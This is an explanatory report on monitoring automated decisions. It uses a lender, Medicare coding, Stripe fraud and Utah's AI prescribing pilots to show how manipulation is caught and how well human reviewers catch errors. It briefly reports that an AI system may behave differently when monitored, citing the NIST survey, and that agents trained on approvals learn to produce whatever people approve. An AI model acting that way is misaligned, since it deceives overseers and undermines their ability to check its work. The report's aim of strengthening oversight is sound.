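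They then used real Medicare data, with death within the year as the outcome. They studied people who had just moved from traditional Medicare to a private insurer, because their earlier diagnoses were recorded when no insurer gained by adding any. As a check, they also ran the method on diagnoses that don't affect payment, where the rate of false reports should be about zero. The estimated rate was statistically indistinguishable from zero for those diagnoses, and well above zero for the two they examined that do affect payment. One was a form of malnutrition, which the government later removed from the payment formula. For the other, they looked at five insurers separately, and two had rates clearly above zero.

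The check on unpaid diagnoses is reassuring, because a general difference between private and traditional patients should have affected those diagnoses too. It does less to answer the earlier objection that the method may count mild cases as false, because insurers may look hardest for mild cases of the illnesses they are paid for. The method also assumes that no unmeasured difference between people affects both the diagnosis and the outcome, and no test can confirm this assumption. For a lender, a recession could make the comparison invalid by changing how much a job protects against default. The lender also needs some approved applicants who reported no job, and there may be very few if its approval rule is strict.

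Chang and colleagues' method requires less because it only ranks insurers. They train a model to predict whether a member has a reported diagnosis from the member's characteristics and the insurer's name. They then change only the name and compare the predictions to estimate what each insurer would have reported for the same people.

In simulations with 20 insurers and large differences between their members, seven audits guided by the best version of the causal method found 4.3 of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 2.6 when an anomaly detector guided the audits. Ranking insurers by their reported rates alone could do worse than picking at random. When the members were alike, the anomaly detector did about as well as the causal method.

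The test on real data is much less convincing. Chang and colleagues had little access to private claims, so they ranked US states by how readily their healthcare providers diagnosed diabetes among 37,893 people in traditional Medicare. They compared the ranking with 104 facts about each state's health system. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which fits the suspicion that these providers game more. But the strongest correlation was only 0.29 (p = 0.036), and chance would produce about four p-values that low in 104 comparisons. The states may also differ in how well their doctors detect diabetes. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and suggest running such a system in the background at first, with people able to see its results but not acting on them.

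### The gaps that NIST found

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) surveys current monitoring practice. It draws on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers, and groups the findings into six categories of monitoring.

| Category | What it asks | Examples of the problems reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
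| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Drift is hard to detect; correct answers are late or missing |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Little is known about who uses it, why, and how it changes their behaviour |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | A system may behave differently when it is being monitored |
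| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Harm may be spread too thinly to show in any one incident |

The survey is mainly about generative AI, although Rao and colleagues consider its concepts relevant to other learned systems. It collects experts' views and doesn't measure how common each problem is.

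When the people being judged try to manipulate a system, the effect on accuracy belongs under functionality and the attempt itself belongs under security. At the lender, analysts might see defaults rise while a separate security team reads the forums, and neither would know what the other had found. The only problem the survey lists specifically under security is deception by the AI system, not by its users.

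Workshop participants wanted to know how to set a baseline for drift and how far a system must move from it before someone acts. The customary PSI thresholds answer this in theory but not in practice, as the lender's 0.056 shows. Human factors produced the widest range of problems and made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers have neglected human factors. Participants also doubted the value of automated requests for feedback, because most people ignore pop-up surveys and unhappy users are the most likely to answer. Users may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can.

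Several of the obstacles are commercial. Companies compete to release products quickly, and participants said that customers have to want monitoring before anyone will pay for it. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. This especially weakens outside intelligence, since a lender that hides its losses can't warn the next victim. Monitoring takes computing power and qualified staff, and both are expensive. Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. A lender has this problem if it tracks the PSI every day because the software calculates it for free, but never pays to check an employer's phone number.

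The survey leaves open how often to monitor, who should do it and who should act on the results. Later research has not settled the last question. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and auditing deployed machine-learning systems, and found that these tools rarely connect a warning to a person accountable for responding to it. Few of the studies had tested their tools in realistic working conditions.

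## Which cases people should check, and what happens next

The online lender's six reviewers have a total of about 960 working hours a month. Signing off the 1,000 loans above $10,000 takes a third of that time, at about 20 minutes a file. The lender has to divide the other 640 hours between files that software has flagged and unflagged files. Somebody also has to act on what the reviewers find.

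### How many alerts are real

Suppose 500 of this month's 100,000 applications involve manipulation. That share, 0.5%, is the base rate. The lender's detection software flags 80% of the manipulated files and 2% of the honest ones:

| | Manipulated | Honest | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 400 | 1,990 | 2,390 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 97,510 | 97,610 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

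Only 17% of the alerts are real. The software wrongly flags a very small share of honest applicants, but they outnumber manipulators 199 to 1. At ten minutes each, the reviewers need about 398 hours to check all the alerts.

In general, if b is the base rate, s is the share of manipulated files that the software flags and f is the share of honest files that it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

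About 68% of the same software's alerts would be correct at a base rate of 5%, but only about 4% would be correct at a base rate of 0.1%.

The lower figure is realistic for some businesses. About one in 1,000 online payments is fraudulent, according to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*. Stripe, which processes payments for other companies, reports in *How we built it* that its fraud software, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If both figures describe the same payments, a million of them include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments that Radar blocks. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. Radar assesses each payment in under 100 milliseconds, so no person can check it first, and people have to look for patterns afterwards.

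The lender has more time, and it can set its software to flag only the more suspicious files. If the stricter setting flags 70% of manipulated files and 1% of honest ones, the reviewers get 1,345 alerts, of which 26% are real. This saves 174 hours but misses another 50 manipulated files, so it makes sense only if the reviewers can put those hours to better use. Reviewers can also start with the alerts where the most money is at stake. A 10% chance of fraud on a $20,000 loan deserves attention before a 30% chance on a $1,000 loan.

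### Files the model is sure about

Another common approach is to send people the cases where the model's decision is least certain. At the lender, these might be applicants with a predicted default risk of 8% to 12%, on either side of the 10% cut-off. This is a sensible way to find accidental mistakes, because a small error in the predicted risk can change the decision in those cases.

Reviewing only the cases inside the band works badly against manipulation. The forger from the earlier example, whose true risk is 30% but who scores 6%, falls outside the band, so no reviewer opens the file. A better forgery might score 3%, which is even further outside it.

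Checking close calls does make cheap manipulation harder. In the earlier points example, applicants buy just enough points to reach the cut-off of 60. Suppose reviewers read every file at 60 or 61 and spot all the gaming. Applicants must then buy their way to 62 to avoid being caught, which those with a true score of 56 or 57 can't afford. The lender keeps out as many unqualified applicants as it would by raising the cut-off to 62, and honest applicants at 60 and 61 don't have to buy any points. But the 2,000 applicants with a true score of 58 or 59 still get loans, because they can reach 62 and reviewers don't check files there.

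Detection software has a similar gap, since a new trick that produces ordinary-looking files sets off no alert. The lender also can't tell from alerts alone what share of manipulation its software catches. If the software catches 80%, somebody has to check the files it passed to find the other 20%.

### Random audits

A random audit is a full check of cases chosen by chance, whatever score the system gave them. A forger can't avoid one by making the file look better, so random audits can catch manipulation that got past both the model and the detection software.

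The drawback is that rare tricks take a long time to turn up. Suppose a new trick affects 0.05% of applications, or 50 a month, and a reviewer who opens such a file recognises the trick 60% of the time. Each audited file then has a 0.03% chance of exposing it. The chance that an audit of n files exposes it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0005 × 0.6)ⁿ,

which is about 26% for 1,000 files. The table shows how this changes with the size of the audit and the number of months.

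| Files audited per month | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 14% | 36% | 59% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 59% | 93% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Only the total number of audited files matters, so auditing 3,000 in one month gives the same chance of catching the trick as auditing 1,000 a month for three months. To be 95% sure of catching it, the lender needs to audit about 10,000 files. At 1,000 a month that takes ten months, during which 500 people use the trick. If a trick affected 1% of applications, the lender would almost certainly catch it in the first month.

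Even these figures are a little optimistic, because a reviewer may dismiss a single odd file as a one-off. If the lender needs to see two examples before it recognizes a new trick, the chance of recognizing it in the first month falls from 26% to about 4%.

The lender could be more likely to catch the trick without reading more files if it drew the 1,000 files only from the 70,000 approved applications, since successful manipulation ends in approval. If all 50 applicants who use the trick get their loans, the chance of catching it in a month rises to 35%. Training reviewers to recognise 90% of such files instead of 60% would help about as much.

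A full check takes about 20 minutes, so an audit of 1,000 files takes about 320 hours. Reviewing alerts takes another 398 hours, and only 640 hours are available in total. The lender has to cut the audit to about 750 files, hire somebody, or use the stricter alert setting and accept the 50 extra misses. I would choose the stricter setting over dropping the audit, because the audit is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on somebody guessing in advance what to look for.

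### Letting some refusals through

An audit can show that a refused applicant told the truth, but not whether that person would have repaid. The earlier remedy was for the lender to approve 300 randomly chosen refused applicants. Payment companies have the same difficulty, since nobody can dispute a payment that never went through. Michael Manapat of Stripe gave a talk on evaluating fraud models, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, where "counterfactual" refers to what would have happened if the company had decided differently.

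A company can keep the cost down by letting through fewer of the payments that look most dangerous, and then weighting the results. Suppose a model wants to block 10,000 payments:

| Model's view | Payments | Share let through | Let through | Turned out to be fraud | Each stands for | Estimated fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 120 | 20 | 2,400 |
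| Very suspicious | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 16 | 100 | 1,600 |

The estimate is 4,000 frauds among 10,000 payments, so 60% of the blocks would be mistakes. Without the weights, the company would divide 136 frauds by 420 payments, get 32%, and think its model is worse than it is. The estimate is still rough, because one more fraud among the 20 very suspicious payments would add 100 frauds to the estimate.

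If a company lets 5% through at random, a criminal who submits 10,000 stolen card numbers would get about 500 accepted, so the company needs to cap how many it lets through from any one source.

### Planted files, outside records and the power to stop

The lender has to measure the 60% recognition rate used in the audit calculation, but real cases are too scarce for this. A random audit of 1,000 files contains about five manipulated ones, fewer than one per reviewer, and nobody knows about the ones reviewers miss.

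The lender can instead plant its own forged files. If it mixes 50 into the month's work and the reviewers catch 30, it can estimate that they catch 60% of forgeries, give or take about 14 percentage points. With 200 planted files, the margin is about seven points. Fifty files take about 16 hours to read and are too few to rank six reviewers, but they can show whether the team as a whole is getting better or worse.

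Planted files test only for tricks that somebody at the lender has thought of. They also have to be hard to recognise as tests, so the invented applicant needs an employer whose phone somebody will answer. The lender must remove the files before it pays out loans on them or uses them to train its next model.

Outside records, such as payroll data or a credit bureau's address history, help only if the applicant doesn't control them. If a reviewer calls the phone number printed on a payslip, a forger's friend may pick up and confirm the job, so the reviewer should look up the employer's number independently.

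Reviewers also need the authority to stop payments. Our lender has too few people to switch its software off and read every file, but it can let any reviewer hold payments on one group of applications for a day and a named manager extend the hold. The lender should set out in advance what justifies a hold, or reviewers may hesitate to delay honest customers over a suspicion.

### From a forged payslip to a new model

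The lender's audit has a 26% chance of exposing the new trick each month, so exposing it takes about four months on average. Suppose that in the fourth month a reviewer opens an audited file, calls the employer named in it, a cleaning company with 4,000 staff, and learns that the applicant has never worked there.

#### Investigation

The reviewer has one forged payslip and doesn't know if there are others. A search shows that 230 applicants have named the company in four months. Its payroll office confirms 30 of them, and the other 200 used the same forged payslip. In 12 of these cases, the borrower used the name of somebody who had never applied. At the average loss of $400 we used earlier, the 200 loans cost the lender $80,000.

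Stripe faces a similar question with card testing, in which criminals make small purchases to find out which stolen card numbers work. A sudden rush of payments at a shop might come from card testing or a marketing campaign. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* describes how Stripe uses machine learning to estimate where card testing is likely, by business, card issuer or type of purchase, and checks individual payments for signs of it.

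#### Confirmation and correction

In a guide to fraud management for its customers, Stripe recommends a confirmation step between investigating an attack and acting on it. Analysts describe the attack in terms of features that software can check, then test candidate rules on past data. The lender might compare two:

| Candidate rule | Forged applications caught | Honest applicants caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
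| Applicant names the cleaning company | 200 | 30 |
| Applicant names the company, and the payslip uses a layout that it dropped last year | 180 | 2 |

The second rule misses 20 forgeries but flags very few of the real cleaners. Even so, the lender should send the matching files to a reviewer rather than refuse them automatically. In Stripe's guide, a new rule can likewise monitor or reroute payments as well as block them. According to the guide, such rules were traditionally static blocks, but the goal is now greater precision, with machine learning working alongside people.

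The new rule applies only to future applications. The lender can also stop loans it has approved but not yet paid out, and try to recover the ones it has paid out.

#### Repair

The lender should cancel the debts the forgers took out in 12 people's names and correct those people's credit records. Its investigation may have delayed loans for some of the 30 real cleaners, so it should explain the delay to them and finish their applications first. If an earlier model had already learned to rate the company's staff as less trustworthy, the lender should also review the applications of the cleaners it refused.

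Repairing harm to the person directly affected can easily miss people who are harmed indirectly. For example, refunding a cardholder after card testing doesn't compensate the merchant. In an account of its response to a wave of card testing, Stripe warns that small merchants can go bankrupt in a few hours. Even small charges can lead to disputes, each of which brings the merchant fees and hours of work. Card networks may then place the merchant in a high-risk programme with higher processing fees.

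#### Retraining

According to American Banker, Stripe labels the card tests that got through its defences and combines them with manual reviews, analyses of fraud patterns and intelligence about new attacks. It then uses the labelled payments to retrain its models quickly. During the wave of attacks, Stripe's engineers also sped up the flow of data into Radar, which allowed them to launch upgraded models.

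The lender should add both the 200 forgeries and the 30 honest cleaners to its training data. If it adds only the forgeries, the next model may learn to refuse anyone who works for the company. The lender should also keep some random-audit results out of the training data and use them to test the new model. Cases that came from alerts resemble what the software already finds, so a model that does well on them may be no better at finding anything else.

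Some of the systems Nirujan and colleagues reviewed can automatically block a new model that falls short of a safety threshold. The lender could add such a check for the forged payslip, and include altered copies of it in next month's planted files to see whether the reviewers now recognise it. After a few more months, somebody should check whether the forgers have started faking another employer's payslips.

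### Utah's schedule for loosening review

Organisations can't always review decisions as heavily as they did at launch, so they need some basis for reducing review. Utah's pilot of AI prescribing has a schedule for this. Bruce (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026) reported on 5 October that the state had approved software from the company Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the service.

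Adults verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The software can choose only from a short list of creams and gels. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and ABC News together give this schedule:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
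| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, by two physicians, before it goes out | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every prescription, afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every reported side effect | None given |

Accounts differ on the timing. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

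The company moves to the next stage only if physicians agree with the software at least 95% of the time, no patient suffers a serious adverse event, and the state approves in writing. After a severe adverse event or critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. Returning to full review is practical here because there are few patients.

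#### What each stage could miss

In the first stage, the physicians can catch a bad prescription before it does harm, but they work from the photos and answers the patient supplied. Suppose a woman wants tretinoin, one of the permitted creams, for wrinkles, and sends photos of a friend who has acne. Unless the identity check compares the faces, both physicians may agree with the software. The 95% target measures whether the software reads the information as a physician would, so false information can go undetected without lowering the score.

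The first stage is also small. If none of 100 patients manipulates the system, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Early patients have had little time to learn which answers get the result they want.

By the second stage, physicians can compare hundreds of cases and might notice the same face under two names. But a patient could have the cream for up to a week before anyone reviews the case. The software rejects people who say they are pregnant, and someone it rejects might then start again and give a different answer. A physician who sees only the final questionnaire would miss this, just as the bank in Berg and colleagues' study nearly lost the evidence of its officers' repeated attempts.

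In the third stage, a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing any single manipulated prescription. Suppose the software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, a trick affects 0.5% of them, and physicians recognise it 60% of the time when they review an affected case. The sample then has about a 26% chance of catching the trick in a month. This trick is ten times as common as the one in the lender's audit, but the chance of catching it is the same because the sample contains only 100 cases. Reviewing every reported side effect won't help much either, since people who lied to get a cream have little reason to complain about it.

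Other parts of the pilot may catch some of this. Patients have weekly check-ins, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and the state says outside auditors will review the software's decisions and stress-test its limits. But the state's medical board has raised concerns about how the prescribing pilots are supervised.

#### Evidence from the refill pilot

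Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions, shows how hard it is to choose a good test for moving to lighter review, because agreement with the software depends partly on which physician reads the case. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the software recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which would fail Nolla's 95% target. But when the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and 97% of the renewals had approval from at least one physician.

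The state originally let Doctronic move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. It now requires 250 for each group of medicines, so that a good record on easy drugs doesn't loosen the checks on harder ones. Once a group reaches 250, physicians review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

Neither the agreement rate nor the number of prescriptions measures how well the software resists manipulation. Outside testers who tried to misuse Doctronic's software found potential vulnerabilities, according to Utah's update on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state concluded that the safeguards make harm to "typical users" much less likely, but this is weak evidence about people who try to fool the software. It also pointed to hard stops that prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances, such as opioids.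 People would have the most reason to lie to get these drugs, and Utah has excluded them from every prescribing pilot so far.

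## How well people notice that a model has been misled

The physicians in Utah's pilots and the lender's six reviewers can stop manipulation only if they recognise it. The audit figures for the lender are based on an assumed recognition rate of 60%, but there is little direct evidence of the real rate. Most of the relevant experiments count how many people correct a model's ordinary errors, not errors caused by deliberate manipulation. The patent-search experiment by Choudhury and colleagues comes closer to testing manipulation, because it involves wording that applicants can choose to their own advantage.

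### The patent-search experiment

To decide whether an invention is new, a patent examiner looks for prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications that describe the same thing. The examiner starts from text written by the applicant, who can hide an old idea by renaming its parts, like the hinge in the earlier example.

Choudhury and colleagues asked participants to find the one earlier patent that was decisive for a patent application. They randomly assigned participants to search with either a machine-learning tool or ordinary keywords, and randomly chose which of them got advice from an expert. Participants with the machine-learning tool did worse than those with keyword search, and the expert advice helped.

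Choudhury and colleagues report that the learned tool favoured earlier patents whose text resembled the application's claims, and that finding the most relevant one took knowledge of the field. If the applicant calls a hinge a "pivot-coupler", a tool that looks for similar text will return patents about pivots and couplers, so the applicant has in effect chosen the search terms. With keyword search, the examiner chooses the terms, and an expert who recognises the part can suggest "hinge".

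This supports premises 5 and 6 of the argument for keeping people involved, since a person supplied information that the application left out. But the researchers gave participants the advice, so the experiment shows that expertise helps once somebody has it, and is weaker evidence about whether examiners working alone would realise they needed it. Participants also only had to find the patent, not notice that the wording was misleading.

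The experiment used only one application, so it can't show how often learned search fails, and another might have favoured the learned tool. Search tools have become better at matching passages by meaning since 2020, so a coined word may now hide a hinge less well, although applicants can adapt their descriptions to the new tools.

Machine learning may still help patent offices. Zheng (2025), in *How Can Innovation Screening Be Improved?*, estimates from US Patent Office data that combining machine learning with human expertise could increase the number of citations patents receive by up to 26%. Citations are a common measure of how much later inventors build on a patent. The estimate concerns the quality of granted patents, and the study doesn't test whether anyone can recognize disguised wording.

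### Teachers who reviewed wrong grades

In most other experiments the researchers supply the wrong output themselves. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a grade of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one student's five answers and a list of which were right. For some teachers the list showed four right answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others it showed one, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system.

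The teachers then gave their own grades. The table shows how far these were from the fair grade on average. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| | Grade labelled as a colleague's | Grade labelled as AI's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

An average of 1.38 would result if 46% of teachers left the grade alone and the rest corrected it fully. The equivalent figure for a harsh AI grade is 53%. Both figures are high for a task in which the list made the answer almost obvious.

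Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap for harsh grades 22% larger, after adjusting for differences between the teachers and their counties (p = 0.003). The unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14%. For lenient grades, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

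Most manipulation at a lender resembles the lenient case, because the forger gets a better decision than the facts justify. Teachers left larger gaps in the lenient case whichever label they saw, perhaps because they disliked lowering a student's mark. A loan reviewer may be similarly reluctant to withdraw an approval. The harsh case is closer to mass reporting, where the software wrongly removes a post and a moderator has to restore it.

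Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), an article about the study, says that younger, more highly qualified and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result. The AI label had a clear effect in each of these groups and no clear effect among other teachers, but the margins of error overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age.

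The study's explanation is also tentative. Statistically, teachers' views of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the effect of the AI label on harsh grades. But the teachers rated ability after they had graded, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just done. On average, the teachers also rated the AI as less able than a colleague, even when its grade was harsh.

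### Reviewers who add errors

So far we have counted only the mistakes that reviewers fail to correct. They can also overturn decisions that were right. If e is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, then review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w.

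Suppose a machine is wrong in 10% of cases. A reviewer who corrects half of its errors but overturns 10% of its right decisions leaves 5 errors per 100 cases and adds 9, which raises the error rate to 14%.

*Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reports three experiments on welfare payments, in which 5,798 people each made 20 decisions about financial support for locals and immigrants. An algorithm made a recommendation and the person had the final say. People did not reliably correct the algorithm's errors, and their own error rate was higher than the algorithm's. Their political preferences affected which kinds of error they made.

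The condition is hard to meet when manipulation is rare. If 1% of the lender's approved files hide a serious risk and reviewers catch 60% of those, they must wrongly refuse fewer than about 0.6% of honest applicants to reduce the number of errors. The lender loses $400 on an average manipulated loan and earns about $120 on an average honest one, so review saves money, before wages, if that rate is below about 2%.

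People may also correct the wrong cases. In an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how well other people had done in a maths test. They had a short profile of each person and could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. Students who could adjust the estimates were less likely to change those with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to make smaller changes when they did. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

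This is worrying if reviewers are supposed to step in when a model is badly wrong. However, the students saw only short profiles, so they may have had no way to tell which estimates were far off. A loan reviewer who reads only the application form is in much the same position.

#### Recommendations that discriminate

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

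About a third of the professionals decided without a model. Another third got grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

People were equally likely to follow the fair model and the generic model. Those who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led people to discriminate against women and against Italian applicants.

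Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithms, rather than automation bias. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by following either model throughout. A model can still worsen decisions when people often ignore it, because they don't necessarily override it in the cases where it is wrong.

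*Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports much greater compliance in two University of Washington studies of people who made hiring decisions with help from a biased AI. The gap between 55% and 90% suggests that compliance depends a lot on the task and how the machine presents its advice, so a lender can't assume that either figure applies to lending decisions.

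### Errors that are easy or hard to see

People catch some errors much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured this with 2,784 online workers who checked figures from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables, each paired with a statement, for example that emissions of a certain type in 2020 were 533, "according to the AI". The researchers wrote the statements themselves to control which were wrong. They used the first three tables to create a good or bad first impression and scored workers on the other seven, four of which were paired with a wrong statement.

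| What was wrong with the figure | Share of people who caught it |
| --- | --- |
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

Every screen showed the rules at the bottom. People did well when they could compare two numbers but badly when they had to understand what the numbers meant. Judging one correct figure also required some knowledge of how companies count emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people handled it correctly.

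For a lender, an easy error to spot is a payslip whose total doesn't match its parts, but a competent forger can avoid it by checking the arithmetic. A made-up job at a real company is more like the third row of the table, because the reviewer has to know something about the company to see the problem. Experiments with accidental errors therefore probably overstate how often people catch manipulation, since a manipulator can choose the kind of error that people miss.

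Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half of the participants could just mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The gap in accuracy disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between participants.

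### Why reviewers miss manipulation

#### Automation bias and counting the same evidence twice

Automation bias is the usual explanation for why people accept a machine's mistakes. The students at ETH provide some evidence for it, since they were less likely to adjust an estimate from the statistical model than an almost identical one from other people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, adds another explanation, anchoring, in which people who see the machine's decision before forming their own are more likely to agree with it.

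But professionals can also give a machine too little weight. In an experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent.

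That mistake could be costly when somebody has forged a document. Suppose a reviewer at a lender finds a payslip convincing, then sees that the model rates the applicant as low risk. The model's score depends on the income stated on the payslip, so these are not two separate reasons to approve the loan. If the file came from an alert, so the chance of manipulation starts at 17%, and an honest payslip is five times as likely as a forged one to look this convincing, the chance should fall to about 4%. If the reviewer counts the score as separate evidence of the same strength, the reviewer's estimate falls to 0.8%, and the file no longer seems worth a phone call.

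#### Rare targets

Reviewers also find it harder to recognise manipulation when they seldom meet it, and this can happen even if they reason perfectly. Suppose an odd font is 20 times as common on forged payslips as on honest ones. If a reviewer finds one in a file that came from an alert, the chance that the file involves manipulation is about 80%. In a random audit, where only one file in 200 involves manipulation, the same font raises the chance to about 9%. A reviewer who is used to finding harmless explanations may well dismiss it.

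The experiments mostly avoid this difficulty because their errors are common. Every teacher in the Greek study saw a wrong grade, and four of the seven figures that counted in Beck and colleagues' experiment were wrong. People who expect errors are probably more alert than someone who has opened 150 genuine files since the last forgery, so the lender should be careful about applying a catch rate from such an experiment to its audits.

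#### Approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi use the term "approval fatigue" to describe how people stop paying close attention when they have to approve one request after another. Their main example is AI agents that keep asking the user for permission to continue. They also describe experienced programmers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are hard to give up because they save time and usually work.

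*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviewers who spend less and less time on each case while approving the same share, or who rarely disagree with the machine even on complex cases. An organisation can also plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them. The paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to the measure. If the lender judged its reviewers by the minutes they spent on each file, they could leave files open without working on them.

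Time may be a poor measure of attention. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones. Total time was almost unrelated to accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better after the researchers controlled for other differences. Planted errors are better evidence because they directly show what reviewers miss.

#### Loss of skill

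In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are less prepared to take over when the machine fails. Mitchell and her co-authors apply this to AI agents and argue that people who oversee a machine gradually lose the abilities they need to oversee it.

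A new reviewer at the lender might spend a year reading only files that software has flagged, with the suspicious parts highlighted. The reviewer may become quick at confirming alerts without learning what an ordinary payslip looks like or where else to look for trouble. That would matter most in a random audit, where nothing is highlighted and the file may contain a trick that is new to the software.

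The argument that reviewers lose skill by relying on software is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in this kind of work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites, among other research, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that fraud reviewers get worse. The experiments on wrong outputs were too short to measure a loss of skill, since the teachers graded one piece of work and the participants in the welfare experiments made 20 decisions each. A test would have to follow reviewers for months, with some of them working without the software.

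Poor reviews can also corrupt the next model's training data if the lender treats every approval as proof that a file was honest. Mitchell and her co-authors describe a similar feedback loop in AI agents, where developers train the system on people's approvals and it learns to produce whatever people will approve without much thought.

### What helps reviewers

#### Information that the model lacks

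The best-supported remedy is to give reviewers something the model doesn't have. In the radiology experiment, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the patient that the AI lacked did. Expert advice had a similar benefit in the patent experiment. Both results support the earlier advice to give the lender's reviewers outside information, such as payroll records.

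The radiologists' results are also a reason not to show reviewers the score without explaining where it comes from. A note that the score relies on the stated income, which nobody has verified, might stop reviewers from treating the score as a second opinion, though the experiment did not test such a note.

#### Incentives, instructions and warnings

Rewards for accuracy have had mixed results. In the welfare experiments, people made fewer errors when they had clearer instructions or an incentive to be accurate, although they still made more than the algorithm. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the workers could win a £0.75 bonus for being in the most accurate 10%, but the bonus made no meaningful difference.

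A possible reason is that the causes of error were different. If people let their politics affect a decision about welfare, a reward for accuracy gives them a reason to put their politics aside, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell which emissions a company should count. Beck and colleagues also mention that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. The lender could offer its reviewers a bonus for every forgery they find, but it would have to make sure they don't start to see forgeries where there are none.

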